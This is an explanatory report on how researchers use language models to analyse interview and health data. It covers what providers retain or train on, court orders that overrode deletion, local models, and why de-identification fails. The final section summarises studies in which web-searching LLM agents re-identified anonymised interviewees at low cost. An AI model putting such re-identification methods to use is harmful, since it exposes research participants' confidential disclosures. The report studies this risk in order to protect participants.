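# Privacy, bias and accountability when researchers analyse data with general-purpose language models

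## How researchers use language models to analyse data

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text, labels or code in response to written instructions. The best known are OpenAI's GPT models (which power ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Researchers in the social sciences, health and public policy have adopted these general-purpose models for work that used to need trained assistants or specialist software, such as sorting interview passages into categories, extracting facts from records and running regressions.

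Using language models to analyse data raises problems of privacy, bias and accountability. Interviews and health records contain information that people gave in confidence, and analysing them with a language model often means sending them to an outside company. The model also makes mistakes, and if it makes more of them for one group than for another, the study can report a difference between the groups that does not exist. When a published result turns out to be wrong, somebody has to explain it, correct it and bear the consequences, which is harder if a program made many of the choices in the analysis.

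### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the instructions and data that a user sends to a model. The model splits the prompt into words or parts of words and calculates a probability for every piece that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer's software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts its training text well. Further training pushes the model towards answers that people rate as helpful.

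The model produces a label that is probable given the prompt and its training, rather than looking up a fixed rule for, say, what counts as a complaint about side effects. This makes it flexible, since a sentence of instructions can replace weeks of programming. It also explains why models characteristically invent quotations from interviews. The same process generates real and invented quotations, and both look equally plausible.

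### Four analytic uses

In an imaginary study of 200 patients who stopped taking a blood-pressure medicine, the researchers have an interview and clinic notes for each patient. They could use a model at four points.

| Use | Example instruction | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Coding text | "Mark every passage where the patient blames side effects for stopping." | A label for each passage |
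| Extracting variables from records | "From each clinic note, list the age, the dose and the date of the last prescription." | A table with one row per patient |
| Writing and running statistical code | "Test whether women stopped earlier than men, adjusting for age." | A script and, if the model can run it, the output |
| Interpreting results | "Explain what the difference between men and women might mean." | A few paragraphs of prose |

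In data analysis, coding means assigning categories to pieces of text or records so that researchers can count and compare them. A researcher can give a language model a ready list of categories (deductive coding) or have it propose categories from the material (inductive coding). In either case, researchers usually check the results against expert codes, the categories that trained people assign to the same material.

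Percentage agreement with expert codes is easy to misread. Suppose that experts find a serious side effect in one post out of a hundred. A program that never reports one agrees with them 99% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. For the useless program both are 0.99, so kappa is zero. Gierbolini-Rivera, Franco Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Qualitative Methods in Health Research*, reviewed 42 studies. In one, ChatGPT looked for adverse drug events in 10,000 Reddit posts and agreed with human annotators on more than 94% of posts for any event and more than 99% for serious events. The second figure is probably less informative, because serious events are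 presumably rare. In the reviewed studies that used ready-made categories for content analysis, kappa and similar measures mostly fell between about 0.7 and 0.96, which is moderate to high agreement.

Extracting variables is similar to coding, except that the answer can be a date or a dose as well as a category. In another of the reviewed studies, researchers applied Llama 3, a model from Meta that anyone can download, to 38 psychosocial-autopsy interviews, in which people who knew someone who died by suicide describe that person's life. The model got 84% of the yes-or-no items right and took 8 days, compared with 4 months for the human team. It did worse on items about behaviour and relationships, where it often reported things that were not in the interviews.

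Researchers can have a language model on a chat website write a statistical script, which they then copy, run and check, or they can use an agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps by itself. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) describes how tools such as the company's own Claude Code can take a dataset and a question, write the analysis code, run it, read the results and revise the analysis without help. In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, social scientists describe having agents turn a minimal implementation of a statistical method into a fully functional one. Any analysis involves many small decisions, such as which records to drop and which variables to adjust for, and an agent makes any that the researcher has not settled in advance.

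Interpretation is the hardest of the four uses to check, because there may be no expert code to compare with. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) separate four levels of meaning: restating what a text contains, sorting it into categories, inferring what it implies, and recasting it in the terms of an outside theory. They mapped 300 items of qualitative research onto a grid built on this scale and found that most existing automated systems cluster at the shallower levels. The health studies are consistent with this. In one, on Japanese interviews, ChatGPT-4 agreed with human coders on more than 80% of descriptive themes but only about 30% of culturally nuanced ones. That model is now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a model's good score on coding is weak evidence that it can be trusted to explain what the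 codes mean.

### Differences from statistical software

A researcher who runs a regression in R or Stata normally uses a program installed on a university computer. The manual gives the formula, and the same data and commands give the same coefficients every time. A language model usually runs on computers outside the university, has no manual that gives a formula for its output, and can give different results for the same data and prompt.

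A general-purpose model normally runs on the computers of its provider, the company that offers access to it. Everything in the prompt, including any interview transcript, therefore leaves the university, and how long the provider keeps it depends on the account and the contract. This creates the privacy risk. The main exception is a local model, such as Llama, whose files researchers can download and run on their own or their university's machines.

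Anyone can look up how a regression coefficient is calculated, but whether a language model labels a patient "angry" or "frustrated" depends on its training text. Researchers cannot inspect that text for the leading commercial models, and even if they could, they could hardly trace a single label back to it. If the text associates anger with the way one group speaks, the model may label that group's members "angry" too often. A comparison of anger between groups would then be biased even if the model's overall accuracy were high.

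The same prompt can give a different label on a second run, because the model picks each piece of text by probability or because the provider has replaced the model in the meantime. In their review, Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues found variation across models or repeated runs in two of six studies of inductive thematic analysis (finding recurring themes without a prior list), but they also write that outputs are reproducible if the prompts stay constant. Both could be true, depending on the set-up. A researcher who fixes the model version and turns down the randomness setting should get much steadier answers than one who types into a chat website. If nobody saved the prompt, the model version and the labels, the researchers may be unable to reconstruct how they reached a disputed finding, which makes it harder to hold them accountable for it.

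### How many researchers do this

Two publishers surveyed researchers in 2025 and got quite different figures for AI use. Elsevier's *Shaping the researcher of the future* found that 58% of more than 3,200 respondents used AI tools for work, while Wiley's *AI Adoption Jumps to 84% Among Researchers* reported 84% adoption in a survey of 2,430 people. Both figures cover uses well beyond data analysis.

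The most useful numbers on analysis itself come from Anthropic's survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used generative AI in their research and 20% used coding agents, which write program code, more than once a week. The most common use was writing code to analyse quantitative data, reported by 97% of the agent users and 77% of the other AI users. These figures imply that around two-thirds of the whole sample had used a model to write analysis code. Agent use varied widely by field, at 39% among economists but only 6% among public health researchers. The respondents had signed up for a study offering access to paid Claude accounts, so the survey probably overstates use in these fields at the time, though use has likely grown since.

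Policy researchers also use general-purpose assistants more than technical tools. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) summarises a survey of 322 members of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, conducted in April and May 2026. In the previous year, 84% had used a general-purpose assistant and 29% an AI coding tool, but only 8% had used an API, which lets a researcher's own program send data to a provider's model.

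Unlike the Anthropic survey, studies by OpenAI suggest that researchers use language models more for reading and writing than for analysis. Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) reported that most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communications, and the smallest share for analysis and calculations. In November Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. These results conflict less with the Anthropic survey than they seem to, because a survey that counts everyone who has ever produced analysis code will find many more people than a message count suggests. One person may draft text daily and run an analysis monthly. Liao and colleagues also compared seven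 technical fields, including biology, physics and engineering, and left out the social sciences, where researchers routinely work with interviews and survey data.

Evidence is mixed on how much scientists check the output of language models. Scientists in the OpenAI study asked the model to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests, though they could have verified other answers outside the chat. Of the 251 scientists OpenAI also surveyed, about 45% said that time spent checking or correcting limited the tool's value, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a Google study that included a survey of more than 600 scientists, also found that verification took substantial time.

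Most researchers seem to be learning to use language models without much help from their employers. Of the policy researchers, 80% had taught themselves, 16% had received training from their university or employer, and nearly four in ten worked at institutions without a formal AI policy. In a Springer Nature survey of 10,480 researchers in March 2026, 11% had institutional funding for their main AI tool, and most used free tools or paid for their tools themselves (*Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows*, 2026). This matters for privacy because a university has little control over data that staff paste into personal accounts.

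### The start of the ethical debate

An early and influential concern arose when ATLAS.ti, a program researchers use to organise and code interviews, offered free analysis to users who shared their data to train its AI tool. An editor at the *Information Systems Journal* thought this posed an ethical dilemma and raised it with colleagues. Eleven of them, who disagreed about whether researchers should use such tools at all, wrote an editorial, *The ethics of using generative AI for qualitative data analysis* (Davison, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024), which set out five concerns.

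The editors' first concern was data ownership and rights. Participants give interviews to a researcher they trust, often over a long relationship. The editors argued that giving this material to a company to improve its product breaks the promise to do no harm, because the researcher cannot guarantee what happens to it afterwards. This argument is strongest against the ATLAS.ti offer and applies less directly where a provider's contract forbids training on the data.

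One demanding standard for privacy and transparency requires researchers to get each person's consent before transferring their data to each specific third party, and to leave out the data of anyone who refuses or does not reply. Under this standard, a company that signs an agreement letting researchers interview its staff does not consent on their behalf.

Their third concern, interpretive sufficiency, was that a model has only the text, without the tone of voice, the facial expressions or what the researcher learned by being there, so its interpretation may be shallow. The fourth was bias. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's results were "skewed towards Western views", and ATLAS.ti warned of stereotypes in its tool's output. The last was researcher responsibility. The researcher must check any patterns the model produces and remains accountable for them, and the editors called blind, automated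 use unethical.

The editorial also notes that some universities, including Oslo, already ran a private GPT service that met national data protection requirements. Davison and colleagues accepted that this could deal with part of the privacy problem, but a private copy of a model may have the same biases and be no better at coding data.

### Evidence from health research

A rapid review by Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues, published in August 2026, shows how far researchers have addressed these concerns in practice. Rapid reviews are systematic reviews that take some shortcuts to save time. The team searched PubMed, Web of Science and Scopus up to 11 December 2025 for peer-reviewed studies in English that used generative AI in qualitative health research. After removing duplicates, they screened 565 records, read 78 papers in full and included 42. One reviewer screened everything and a second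 checked a 30% sample. Thirty of the 42 studies dated from 2025, and ChatGPT accounted for nearly two-thirds of the models used, so the results provide little evidence about Claude or Gemini.

The models were much faster than people, with one study reporting 97% faster analysis, although preparation and checking took up some of the time saved. In four of the five studies that used models to pull illustrative quotes from the data, the models fabricated, paraphrased or misattributed some quotes. The authors concluded that models can help with early-stage analysis while people remain responsible for interpretation.

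Ethical safeguards appear limited. Researchers usually protected privacy through de-identification, removing names and other direct identifiers from the data. Some teams also used local models or company-protected versions of commercial ones, but it was often unclear what cloud providers kept and for how long. Many studies were exempt from review by an ethics board, the committee that approves research on people, because their data were anonymised or public. De-identification was therefore both the main protection for participants and, in many cases, the reason no board examined the study in full.

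Few papers described asking participants for consent to the use of AI specifically. Some teams may have asked without reporting it, so the review cannot show how often participants knew that AI was used. But the reported practice falls far short of the consent from each participant that Davison and colleagues wanted.

Researchers seldom evaluated algorithmic bias. The review cites only six of the 42 studies under bias and equity, and in those, researchers usually responded by refining the prompt or reflecting on the output. Neither approach measures whether errors differ between groups. One study found that ChatGPT gave different HIV-prevention information when the prompt specified a person's race. The information was more tailored, which may be useful, but a model that responds to race in this way could also respond to it when coding an interview.

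Papers also reported prompts and versions inconsistently, and did not always say whether the researchers had used a free or a paid version. Without those details, another team cannot rerun the analysis, and a participant cannot find out from the paper which company received the interview or on what terms.

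## What happens to data sent to a provider

Suppose one of the 200 patients in the imaginary blood-pressure study tells the interviewer that her tablets made her faint at work and that she has hidden this from her employer. A researcher gives the transcript to a language model and asks for codes. The provider may then keep the transcript for a month or for several years. The type of account and a few settings mostly determine how long the provider keeps it and who can read it.

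### Upload and processing

The researcher's browser or program encrypts the transcript before sending it, so anyone who intercepts it sees only scrambled text. The provider then has to decrypt it, because a model cannot code scrambled text. Other companies can be involved in this step. OpenAI, for example, uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt API requests sent to its US and European addresses. If the researcher has connected the model to an outside tool, the company behind that tool may also receive the text, and that company's own rules then apply.

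A university may also care where its data is stored and processed. OpenAI's API customers can choose among ten regions for storing their data, though most require the company's approval. But OpenAI promises to run the model inside the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates. If a British team selects the United Kingdom, OpenAI stores its interviews there but may process them elsewhere.

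When the model processes the text, it produces intermediate calculations. OpenAI may keep these in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, so that a second question about the same transcript takes less computation. It may do this even for customers with zero data retention, a contract setting under which a provider agrees not to store prompts or answers after processing them. Normally, no one reads the data at this stage.

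### Logs and human reviewers

Providers keep logs of prompts and answers partly so that they can look for misuse. OpenAI's API logs may contain the full text, together with the results of automated checks, and the company keeps them for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within the same period, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

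Some features store a further copy. If the researcher uploads the 200 transcripts as files, or submits them as a batch job (many requests processed together), OpenAI keeps that material until someone deletes it. Batch jobs are a natural way to code thousands of passages. A team that knows only about the 30-day limit could leave a complete set of interviews on OpenAI's servers for years.

Human reviewers read some of the chats from personal Gemini accounts, partly to judge and improve the answers. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before passing it to an outside reviewer. This hides the researcher's identity, but the reviewer would still read anything the chat contains about a patient, such as an account of fainting at work. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. For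 university and business accounts, Google promises that people will not review chats without permission.

Anthropic describes tighter limits on who can read stored conversations from organisations that use its strongest models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read these conversations by default. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a member of a small approved group may open it, and the access is recorded in a log that the reviewer cannot alter.

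In both personal and business accounts, Anthropic keeps conversations flagged as breaking its usage policy for up to two years, and the scores from its automated checks for up to seven years. An interview about drug use, abuse or a suicide may contain language that these checks look for. It is unclear how often they flag research material by mistake, but researchers on these subjects shouldn't assume that their data will be kept for only the usual 30 days.

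The researcher's own university may also be able to see the data. Google gives administrators of university accounts audit logs of how staff use Gemini, and OpenAI lets enterprise customers download compliance logs and keep them for as long as they choose. This gives the university some control, which is normally reassuring, but less so if the study is about, for example, harassment among the university's own staff.

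### Use in training

Training is the hardest use to undo, because deleting a transcript does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who switches off training still cannot withdraw data from finished models or from training runs already under way. Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026), in *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, list as a risk of using commercial models for interviews that a model may memorise confidential text and later reproduce it. The chance is probably small for any single transcript, but a participant would be unlikely to find out if it happened.

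OpenAI trains on chats from its Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, opting out applies only to new conversations, so it doesn't cover a transcript uploaded earlier. If a user who has opted out clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. A research assistant who gives a thumbs-up to a good set of codes could therefore make the interview transcript available for training.

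Google trains on chats from personal accounts while a setting called Keep Activity is on. Even with the setting off, it may train on feedback and may turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

The terms for organisations are stricter. OpenAI and Google do not train on data from university and business accounts unless the customer agrees, and the same applies to data sent through OpenAI's API. In the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google promises not to use prompts to improve its products when use of the API is paid, which requires an account with active billing. Anthropic's training setting applies to its consumer plans, while its contracts with organisations govern how it may use their data.

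### Deletion, and the terms by account

When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account at once. OpenAI and Anthropic then normally take up to 30 days to erase it from their systems. Google keeps any chat that a human reviewer has seen for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

The providers' own pages, most of them updated in 2026, set out the following terms.

| Account | Does the provider train on the data? | How long does it keep prompts and answers? | Main exceptions |
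|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal and security needs; feedback allows training |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu | Not by default | As long as the administrators choose; up to 30 days after deletion | Legal requirements |
| OpenAI API | Not by default | Up to 30 days in logs | Files and batch jobs stay until deleted |
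| OpenAI API, zero data retention | Not by default | Not kept after processing | 24-hour cache; some features and models; images flagged as possible child abuse |
| Claude Free, Pro, Max | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, for training; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Claude for Work, Enterprise | Contract decides | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |
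| Anthropic API | Contract decides | Up to 30 days | Stored files; up to 2 years if flagged |
| Anthropic API, zero data retention | Contract decides | Not kept after processing | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models |
| Gemini, personal account | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Up to 3 years if a person reviewed the chat |
| Gemini, university or business account | Not without permission | 18 months by default; administrators can choose 3 or 36 | Feedback up to 18 months |
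| Gemini API, paid | Not to improve products | A limited period, to detect misuse | Legal requirements |

Claude for Work and Anthropic API accounts both belong to organisations, but Claude for Work keeps a chat until somebody deletes it, while the API deletes it automatically. Many researchers have neither type of account. Most respondents to the Springer Nature survey used free tools or paid for their own, which suggests that much research data falls under the personal terms, the weakest in the table.

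OpenAI must approve each customer for zero data retention, which does not cover batch jobs or uploaded files. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the setting from a particular customer for particular models after giving notice.

Zero retention has become harder to offer with the strongest models. Some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, and a provider that stores nothing will find this difficult to detect. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six such models, among them Claude Fable 5.2. The rule also applies to customers who use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, where the cloud company holds the stored data.

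OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, announced in August. An automated system looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive a warning about the type of activity but cannot read the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies' policies as a difference between rivals. That difference may narrow, since Anthropic is introducing its own system with customer-controlled storage and has offered some customers a temporary exemption until it is ready.

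Anthropic applies zero retention to whole workspaces, which are divisions of a customer's account, and does not offer it to workspaces that can use Fable 5.2. A research team could therefore promise an ethics board zero retention, later switch to a better model such as Fable 5.2, and break the promise without noticing. Keeping interviews in a workspace without access to such models would prevent this.

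These terms don't determine whether a researcher may send the data. PhysioNet, a repository of hospital records, for example, has its own rules on the use of language models.

### How researchers misread the terms

In *Bridging consciousness and AI* (2025), Martínez-Pernía, Troncoso and colleagues analysed interviews with 28 people who had watched videos of sports accidents. They removed identifying details and pasted each interview into ChatGPT Plus, a paid personal account. They wrote that OpenAI does not train on data entered through the user interface, and that they had used the interface instead of the API to protect sensitive information.

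The team chose ChatGPT Plus over the API because they believed it was safer, but its default terms gave the interviews less protection. OpenAI has excluded API data from training by default since 1 March 2023, before it released GPT-4, the model they used. Plus accounts share data for training by default, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. The team may have switched the setting off, but they gave the interface itself as their reason for considering the interviews secure. Removing identifying details probably limited the harm. The journal's reviewers did not correct the mistake.

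Morgan (2025) took more care but left a different gap. In *Query-Based Analysis*, Morgan used ChatGPT to find themes in six focus groups with relatives of people with dementia, and opted out of having the data used for training. Opting out does stop OpenAI from training on new conversations, but Morgan concluded more broadly that this step and the anonymisation of the transcripts together ensured participants' privacy.

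Opting out of training does not stop OpenAI from storing the conversation. Two other companies also received Morgan's data. The transcripts, each about 15,000 words before Morgan cut the moderator's questions, were too long for ChatGPT at the time, so Morgan tried two outside services that accept long documents, ChatPDF and ChatDOC, and used ChatDOC for the final analysis. A ChatGPT account setting does not affect what those companies do with a file. To know what happened to the data, a focus group participant would have needed the terms of all three companies.

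### How a court overrode deletion

The New York Times and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI, alleging that it trained ChatGPT on their work without permission. They wanted records of what ChatGPT had produced for its users. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan write in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* that the order covered logs that users had asked OpenAI to delete and logs that privacy laws required it to erase. Within days she refused a request to reconsider.

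The preservation order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, and API customers without zero data retention, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Enterprise and Edu accounts were exempt, and zero-retention customers were unaffected because OpenAI had not stored their data. If a researcher deleted an interview from a Plus account in June 2025, OpenAI would still have had it 30 days later. This was consistent with OpenAI's deletion terms, which already made an exception for legal requirements, but few participants would have understood "deleted within 30 days" in that way.

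The two sides then agreed to end the order, and the court approved their agreement on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep most of the data it had already set aside and continue preserving data from certain accounts. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. In October OpenAI announced that it would keep storing a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. The period starts before the order, presumably because chats that users had deleted in April had not yet been erased when the judge issued it.

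A separate dispute concerned chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. In July 2025 the plaintiffs asked for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million, with personal information removed, and the plaintiffs accepted but reserved the right to ask for more. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. Judge Wang rejected this on 7 November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, reasoning that even unrelated chats could be relevant to its fair use defence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

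Stein accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found three protections sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secret wiretaps. According to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein thought the comparison weak because ChatGPT users had handed over their data voluntarily. That is reasonable for someone who typed in their own thoughts, but it fits a research participant badly, because the researcher entered the data and the participant may never have heard of the account.

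The sample was random and ran from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). If OpenAI drew it from at least 20 billion chats, the chance that it included any given one was at most about one in a thousand. For a team that had used 100 separate conversations, the chance that at least one was included would be up to

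$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{100} \approx 0.095$$

or a little under one in ten. The plaintiffs' lawyers and experts were presumably not looking for patients, and OpenAI had tried to strip out personal details. But the researchers concerned would not know whether their interviews were in the sample, and so could not tell their participants.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these dated from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. The judge promised to give fuller reasons later and postponed deciding whether to penalise OpenAI.

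ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes a cybersecurity lawyer who concluded that courts may one day obtain people's chats whatever their privacy settings. This seems right for personal accounts, but it is too broad as a general rule for researchers, because both the 2025 preservation order and the sample of 20 million chats excluded Enterprise and Edu accounts. The sample also excluded API traffic. Using a university account made a difference in this case, although another court could draw the line elsewhere.

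### Unpublished research

Researchers also give models their own unpublished ideas, and a provider that does its own research could in principle benefit from them. If a laboratory worked through an unpublished result with a model and the provider announced something very similar a few months later, the resemblance alone would not show a leak, because groups working on the same problem often reach similar results. The provider might deny having seen the work, and the denial might well be true.

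The laboratory could not check which employees had opened its conversations or what text went into training, because the provider holds those records. Anthropic offers some organisations that use its strongest models a log of access to their data, but such a log would not cover what went into training. A well-known scientist could at least get a reporter to ask the provider, whereas a patient whose interview was sent to the same company would be unlikely to know there was anything to ask about.

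### Running a model locally

A local model runs on the researchers' own or their university's machines, so no provider receives the transcript or holds a log that a court could order it to preserve. The team can delete the files itself, but it is also responsible for securing them, since the theft of a laptop containing interviews is also a data breach.

Running a model on one's own computer mainly requires enough memory. ChatQDA, the tool that Ngo and colleagues built for coding interviews, runs gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. The model contains 20.9 billion numbers, which would take up about 42 gigabytes at 16 bits each, a common format. That is more than most laptops can hold in memory. OpenAI instead stored most of the numbers at roughly 4 bits, a technique called quantisation, which loses some precision but cuts the files to about 14 gigabytes. The model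 can therefore run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. It also uses only about 3.6 billion of its numbers at each step, which makes it faster. Bigger models need specialised hardware, which for most researchers means a university server.

Setting up a local model also takes skill. It often involves typing commands, choosing among quantised versions and adjusting settings, which few interview researchers have learned to do. ChatQDA hides most of this behind a chat window like ChatGPT's, where the researcher uploads a document and asks questions about it.

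Ngo and colleagues tested ChatQDA with only four people, two new to qualitative research and two with more experience. Each coded a five-page interview by hand, spent another hour coding it with ChatQDA, and then completed a questionnaire and an interview. On a five-point scale, participants gave an average of 3.75 to the statement that the tool helped them finish more quickly, and 3.0 to their trust in it. One participant estimated that it was only 50–60% accurate at picking out relevant excerpts, and noticed that it found eight excerpts and then assigned codes to ten. The model dates from 2025 and newer ones of its size have probably improved, but a team that chooses a small local model for privacy may still have to accept more errors.

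The participants were also unsure that the tool protected the data, and their ratings of its security clustered around the midpoint. Three of the four agreed that they were concerned about data collection and privacy while using it. With only four participants, these figures mean little. One participant pointed out that users cannot know whether a downloaded model contains malicious code that takes their data. This worry is sensible, because the software that loads and runs a model could send data elsewhere, even though the numbers that make up the model cannot do so by themselves.

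Ngo and colleagues recommend that such tools show whether they are making network connections, state what they store, and give the model's source and version, with a checksum that lets users confirm nobody has altered the files. A researcher can also disconnect the computer from the internet before opening the transcripts. If the tool still works, it does not need to send the transcripts anywhere, and if the computer stays offline until the researcher has removed the data, the tool cannot send them later.

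## Why removing names may not protect participants

De-identification was the main protection for participants in the health studies that Gierbolini-Rivera and colleagues reviewed. It works only if nobody can identify a person from the details that remain, and language models that can search the web have made it much easier to identify people this way.

### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a name, an email address or a patient number, points to one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a job, a home town or an unusual event, fits many people but rules out most others. Software finds many direct identifiers easily, because phone numbers and email addresses have recognisable forms, but almost any phrase can be an indirect identifier. *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (2026) sorts the identifiers in interview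 transcripts into six groups, which include habits and experiences, organisations, and hidden information in the file.

Suppose that the patient who fainted at work also mentions that she drives a school bus, lives in a certain small town and used to be a nurse. Her county has 240,000 adults (all the numbers here are invented). If one adult in 1,000 drives a school bus, 240 people fit the first detail. If one in 40 lives in the town, about six of those drivers live there. If one in 60 used to be a nurse, the expected number of other people who match all three details is

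$$240{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{40} \times \frac{1}{60} = 0.1$$

She is therefore probably the only person who matches, although none of the details is secret or unusual. The calculation assumes that the details are unrelated. If the bus depot is in the town and half the drivers live there, two other people would match on average, and a searcher would need one more detail, such as her age.

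*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of people in the United States.

Someone who knows the patient needs less information to identify her. Her employer presumably remembers which driver fainted, and would learn from the transcript that she had hidden the cause. Most of the harm comes after a reader recognises the person, because the reader then learns everything else she told the interviewer.

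### Three separate risks

A transcript without names can still expose a participant through the provider, a reader of a published dataset, or a model trained on the text.

The provider keeps the transcript for as long as its terms allow. Removing names helps protect the patient from the provider's staff, since an employee who opens a flagged conversation has little reason to work out who the patient is. But a published dataset is open to anyone indefinitely, and a few readers, such as an insurer or a former partner, may have a reason to identify the patient. A model trained on the transcript might also reproduce part of it for a stranger.

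A safeguard against one privacy risk may do nothing about another. A team that codes its interviews with a local model on an offline computer doesn't share them with any model provider. But if the team then posts the transcripts in an open archive, any reader can try to identify the participants, and AI companies may collect the transcripts as training text.

### The Anthropic Interviewer dataset

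On 4 December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its model Claude had asked professionals how they use AI. The company had removed some identifying details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) tested whether a widely available language model with web search could identify the 125 scientists among the interviewees.

Twenty-four of the 125 scientists had mentioned at least one published work. Li linked six of these 24 interviews (25%, or about 5% of all the scientists) to specific publications. A link to a paper narrows the interviewee down to its authors, and some of the six works were theses or dissertations, which have a single author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

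Some of the scientists had doubted their own technical skills or criticised colleagues, and some had described uses of AI that an employer or journal might forbid. The day after the release, Li wrote to Anthropic and proposed that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again.

Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified the consent in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026. According to Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, a spokesperson also said that Anthropic follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research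 where people expect anonymity.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission, but it is less convincing on whether participants understood the risk. The interviewer's script for the general workforce, a different group from the scientists, included a promise that answers "won't be personally attributed to you", and Li points out that people reveal themselves gradually over an interview without noticing how much they have said. The answer also would not help most academic researchers, who promise confidentiality and rely on de-identification to keep that promise.

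### Larger tests

Lermen and colleagues tried a different set-up on the same 125 scientists, examining the 33 who had talked about their past research. Their AI agents named someone in 11 cases and refused or gave no answer in the other 22. The team judged nine of the 11 names correct, a precision of 82%.

Secondary accounts report this result as either 9 of 33 or 9 of 125, and both are correct. The first figure (27%) is the success rate among the interviews the team attempted. The second (7%) is a minimum for the whole group, because the team did not attempt the other 92.

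Neither study had a list of who the interviewees really were. Li and Lermen's team checked matches by hand against public records, and Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either study. Some matches may be wrong, which would reduce the risk to the interviewees but put other people at risk by attributing to them private remarks from interviews they never gave.

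To measure accuracy properly, Lermen and colleagues also tested 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. After removing the links and other direct identifiers, they asked the agents to identify each user. The agents got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, a precision of 90%, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. The test's weakness is that these users weren't trying to hide, so they were probably easier to identify than an interviewee who expects anonymity.

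Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, went through all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and matched 43 (3.4%) to a person. They counted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four separate runs, which rules out lucky guesses but not consistent mistakes. The rate was higher for scientists than for other workers.

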